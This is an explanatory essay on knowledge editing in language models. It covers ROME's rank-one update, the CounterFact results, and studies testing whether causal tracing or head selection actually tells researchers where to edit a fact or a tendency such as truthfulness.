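ROME changes a single middle MLP. The MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. Meng and colleagues put those vectors in a matrix $W$ and treat the list of all the neurons' activations as one key $k$, so the output is $Wk$. (For Geva and colleagues, by contrast, each neuron has a key of its own.) To make a model say that the capital of Ireland is Cork, they need a matrix that returns a new value $v_*$ for Ireland's key $k_*$ and changes as little as possible for other keys. The solution is

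$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

- $k_*$ is the average of the layer's activations at the last token of "Ireland" after 50 short random openings. It identifies the subject but not the question.
- $v_*$ is the output the layer should give for Ireland. An optimiser looks for a vector that makes the whole model answer "Cork", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Ireland is a".
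- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the desired output and the current one.
- $C$ records how strongly the neurons are active, and which are active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse shifts the change towards neurons that other text uses less.
- The denominator scales the change so that $\hat{W}k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly.

In a made-up layer with two neurons, Ireland's key is $(1, 1)$. The neurons are uncorrelated in ordinary text, and their squared activations average 4 and 1, so $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25. The edit changes the output for Ireland by the full gap. It changes the output for a subject with the key $(1, 0)$, which uses only the more active neuron, by $0.25/1.25 = 20\%$ of the gap, and the output for $(0, 1)$ by 80%. Without $C$, both would change by 50%.

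ROME's edit can change the output vector of every neuron in the layer, each by a different multiple of the same vector. So if ROME works, that may be evidence about the layer, but it doesn't support the claim that a few neurons hold the fact.

### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually judge edits on reliability, generality and locality. Yao, Wang and colleagues recommended adding portability. The examples suppose that someone has edited a model to give Cork as Ireland's capital.

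| Measure | What it tests | Example of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited prompt | "The capital of Ireland is" gives "Cork" |
| Generality | Paraphrases of it | "Ireland's capital city is" gives "Cork" |
| Locality | Other facts | "The capital of France is" still gives "Paris" |
| Portability | Consequences of the new fact | The river through Ireland's capital is the Lee, not the Liffey |

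Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to write into a model. They counted an edit as reliable if it made the false object more probable than the true one, which is easier than making it the top answer. Their test of locality used similar subjects for which the original object is correct. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
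|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In the first row, GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in over a fifth of cases, so some of these edits replaced facts the model hadn't learned. ROME is the only method in the table that does well on all three measures. That result doesn't show that ROME edits the right place, because the methods also differ in how they calculate the change, and the fine-tuning baseline changed a single layer too.

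A better test keeps the method fixed and varies the location. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at every combination of layer and token, it worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Generality peaked at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing and editing the same fact

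Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and averages can agree even if tracing is no use for an individual fact. In this invented example, layer 6 has both the higher average tracing effect and the higher average edit success:

| | Tracing, layer 6 | Tracing, layer 17 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fact B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
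| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For fact B, however, the tracing effect is larger in layer 17, while the edit still works better in layer 6.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, restoring five layers at a time, and scaled the result so that 1 meant a full recovery of the answer's probability. They also edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, from the first to the last, and scored the edits by

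$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. Raising "Cork" from 20% to 60%, for instance, would score 0.5.

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, although ROME and a related method, MEMIT, successfully edit facts in layers 4–9.

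In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation between layers must come from that one. An edit at the subject's position in the last layer can be expected to fail regardless of where the fact is stored, because no attention layer remains to carry the result to the end of the prompt. Scores at the other layers were nearly perfect, which left little variation for tracing results to explain.

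#### Five editing problems and four methods

This objection applies less to the rest of the study. Hase and colleagues suspected that writing a false answer into the model might have little to do with where the true one is stored, so they devised four more problems that are closer to tracing. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain".

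| Problem | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy |

They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its change over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2%.

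The clearest positive result came from fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing, so the larger gain may reflect how the model handles noise more than where it stores the fact. Even here, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

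The findings held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, on tests of paraphrases and similar subjects, and when the search zeroed activations instead of adding noise. They held even for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where editing five layers should have covered the whole location.

The study was limited to models with at most 6 billion weights. It also searched for layers rather than neurons or circuits, so a finer search might still find better places to edit. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but a researcher can choose one good layer for the whole model, and tracing each fact separately adds almost nothing.

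### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues' own explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose three layers add 2, 3 and 1 to Dublin's lead over Cork. Someone could edit a fourth layer, which had contributed nothing, to subtract 10. Cork would then lead by 4, although the weights that favoured Dublin would be unchanged.

ROME is well suited to overriding because the optimiser adjusts $v_*$ until the whole model gives the new answer, so $v_*$ includes whatever is needed to outweigh the other layers. This could explain why edits succeeded as late as layer 25, which Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers doesn't cover.

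Hase and colleagues offer a broader version of the hypothesis, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because earlier research found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests it matters where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues cite a different study, which found that reordering layers made little difference, but neither group tested the point.

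A simpler explanation is that tracing measures where the activations carry information about the answer, while editing depends on where changing the weights can alter that answer. A layer that receives a fact from earlier layers could score highly in tracing without storing it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in how the model processes the subject, wherever the fact is stored, but they ran no edits to test this.

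The tracing scores for individual facts may also be too noisy to predict anything, since noise weakens any correlation. Hase and colleagues' results don't rule this out, but they found similar results with several window sizes and with zeroing, so the noise would have to affect all these versions of the search.

### Edits that do not carry over

If an edit overrides one answer but leaves the original association in place, the model should often still answer related questions from the old association. In one example, an edit changes the university a model gives for Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to Harvard, so the model should also say that he went to university in Boston, not Dublin. According to Niu and colleagues, earlier tests found about 50% accuracy on such related questions (portability), compared with about 90% on simple paraphrases.

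Niu and colleagues tested whether facts edited with ROME also hold in reverse (symmetry) and when reworded with synonyms (synonymy). In the synonymy test, for example, a model edited to change Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics should call him a linguist. The table gives the share of edits that worked on the original prompt, then the share that passed the symmetry or synonymy test.

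| Edited relation | Test | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to its capital | Symmetry | 99.79%, then 25.17% | 100%, then 33.64% |
| Capital to its country | Symmetry | 96.37%, then 23.71% | 100%, then 33.40% |
| Person to field of work | Synonymy | 99.82%, then 52.35% | 100%, then 58.36% |

The low symmetry scores follow from ROME's formula. Making Rome the capital of Canada changes the output for Canada's key, but a prompt that begins with "Rome" has a different key, whose output the edit is designed to preserve. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing the reverse association takes a second edit. So the scores show that ROME doesn't change everything that should follow from a new fact, but they aren't evidence that it edited the wrong layer.

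The occupation test is more damaging to ROME. The subject is still Anaxagoras, so the key should be much the same, and only the form of the answer changes. If an edit had replaced his field in the model's representation of him, it should pass, yet over 40% of edits failed in both models. In those cases the optimiser may have found a vector that favours the word "linguistics" without representing his new field.

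Some consequences of an edit carry over. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine", a claim that was not in the edit. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning, though they found it somewhat less fluent. ROME therefore changes more than the model's answer to one prompt, but its effects are uneven.

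Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on grammar and didn't find the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site. It was missing for many individual facts too. They object to Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change its behaviour. They think the problem is that current methods edit only MLPs, and that researchers need to understand the entire circuit. It is reasonable to hope this would help, but their experiments don't include an edit guided by a circuit.

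### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Many researchers edit the unit they have found and treat success as confirmation. Hase and colleagues point out that such an experiment doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this by finding the best edit they could at both chosen and random locations.

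Their example was truthfulness rather than a stored fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Following an existing method called inference-time intervention, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They then added a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector was based on the difference between that head's average activations for true and false answers.

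This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. In 16 trials, doing the same at 16 random heads worked much worse ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). These results met the usual standards for having located truthfulness.

But the search and the edit used the same activations. If a head's output barely separates true answers from false ones, the vector calculated from it will be mostly noise, so a poor result doesn't mean that nothing could be done with that head. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit to favour true answers over false ones. In simplified notation, the edit changes the residual stream from $r$ to

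$$r + (a \cdot o) \sum_h W_h b_h.$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ converts head $h$'s output into a contribution to the stream. Training sets $b_h$, the direction to add through head $h$, and $a$, which is used to compute the edit's strength from the heads' current outputs. Setting $b_h$ to zero for the other heads restricts the edit to a chosen subset.

Trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model. In many cases, trained edits to the same random heads that had failed before worked as well too. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were about as effective on their own, and the classifier had not been especially accurate on any of them. If the sample is typical, roughly a fifth of the model's heads would work, and truthfulness can't be located separately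 in each one.

However, restricting the edit to one head limits only where it writes, not what it reads, because $a$ can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than the text the model generates. Wang and Veitch accept that these heads might be special for what the model knows, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

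Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that many different changes might encourage, whereas a fact requires one particular answer for one subject, so the experiment doesn't show that a random head could store the capital of Ireland. But it shows that comparing an edit with edits at random locations can mislead when the edit is a fixed formula. Dai and colleagues' comparison for knowledge neurons has this weakness, since they wrote the same fixed vectors into the chosen neurons and the random ones.

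### Where location may still help

Location seems to matter more when the edit is more constrained. Zeroing a neuron can only remove what that neuron contributes, so the choice of neuron matters a great deal. That is why, in Chang and colleagues' tests on memorised text, removing the neurons found by a search did far more damage than removing random ones. A trained edit can add whatever is needed to the stream, so it can succeed in many places. Wang and Veitch's results fit this pattern, because the selected heads clearly beat random ones only when the edit was fixed.

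A better search can also improve an edit. Many edits fail to carry over to other wordings of a fact. When Chen, Cao and colleagues erased inconsistent facts, the erasures carried over much better if they chose neurons that scored consistently.

Research on circuits gives another reason to care about where an edit is made. Yao and colleagues examined how edits change the circuits that recall facts. After a ROME edit, the new information entered mainly at the edited layer, and mover heads then carried it to the last token. Fine-tuning instead wrote the new answer directly into the model, where it dominated later predictions. ROME thus seems to use the model's existing recall mechanism, which could explain why it affects similar subjects less than fine-tuning does. Causal tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and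 colleagues accept this, although they would prefer to see it tested fact by fact. None of these studies compares an edit guided by a circuit with an equally powerful edit placed at random.

Location may matter most when the aim is to remove information. A company that updates a prime minister's name may not care if the old name remains somewhere in the weights, as long as the model doesn't produce it. Overriding a private address may not be enough, because another wording or later training could bring it back. Hase and colleagues tested erasure and found that tracing was little help, but they measured the answer's probability, not whether the information could be recovered.

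### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would compare edits at three kinds of site: units found by a search, random units, and the units that performed best when many edits were tried. Every edit would have the same number of adjustable weights, the same limit on the size of the change and the same amount of training. The random units should come from the same layers as the found ones, since otherwise a difference in results might only show that some layers are better to edit than others. Researchers should choose the best units using different prompts from those in the final test, so that luck doesn't inflate their score.

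The test should use facts the model can already recall and score each edit on paraphrases, on inferences from the new fact and on damage to other facts. It should include only inferences the unedited model can make from the original fact, because a model that can't reverse a fact it learned in training can hardly be expected to reverse an edited one. If the edit is meant to erase a fact, researchers should also try to recover the old answer by rewording the question and by training the model further.

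Researchers should repeat this comparison with several limits on the size of the change. If the found units beat random ones and come close to the best, the search is a useful guide to editing. If they beat random units only when the change must be small, they are efficient places to edit, but a successful large edit there is not evidence that they store the fact. If random units do as well under every limit, the search doesn't help with editing, even if the units it found store the fact.
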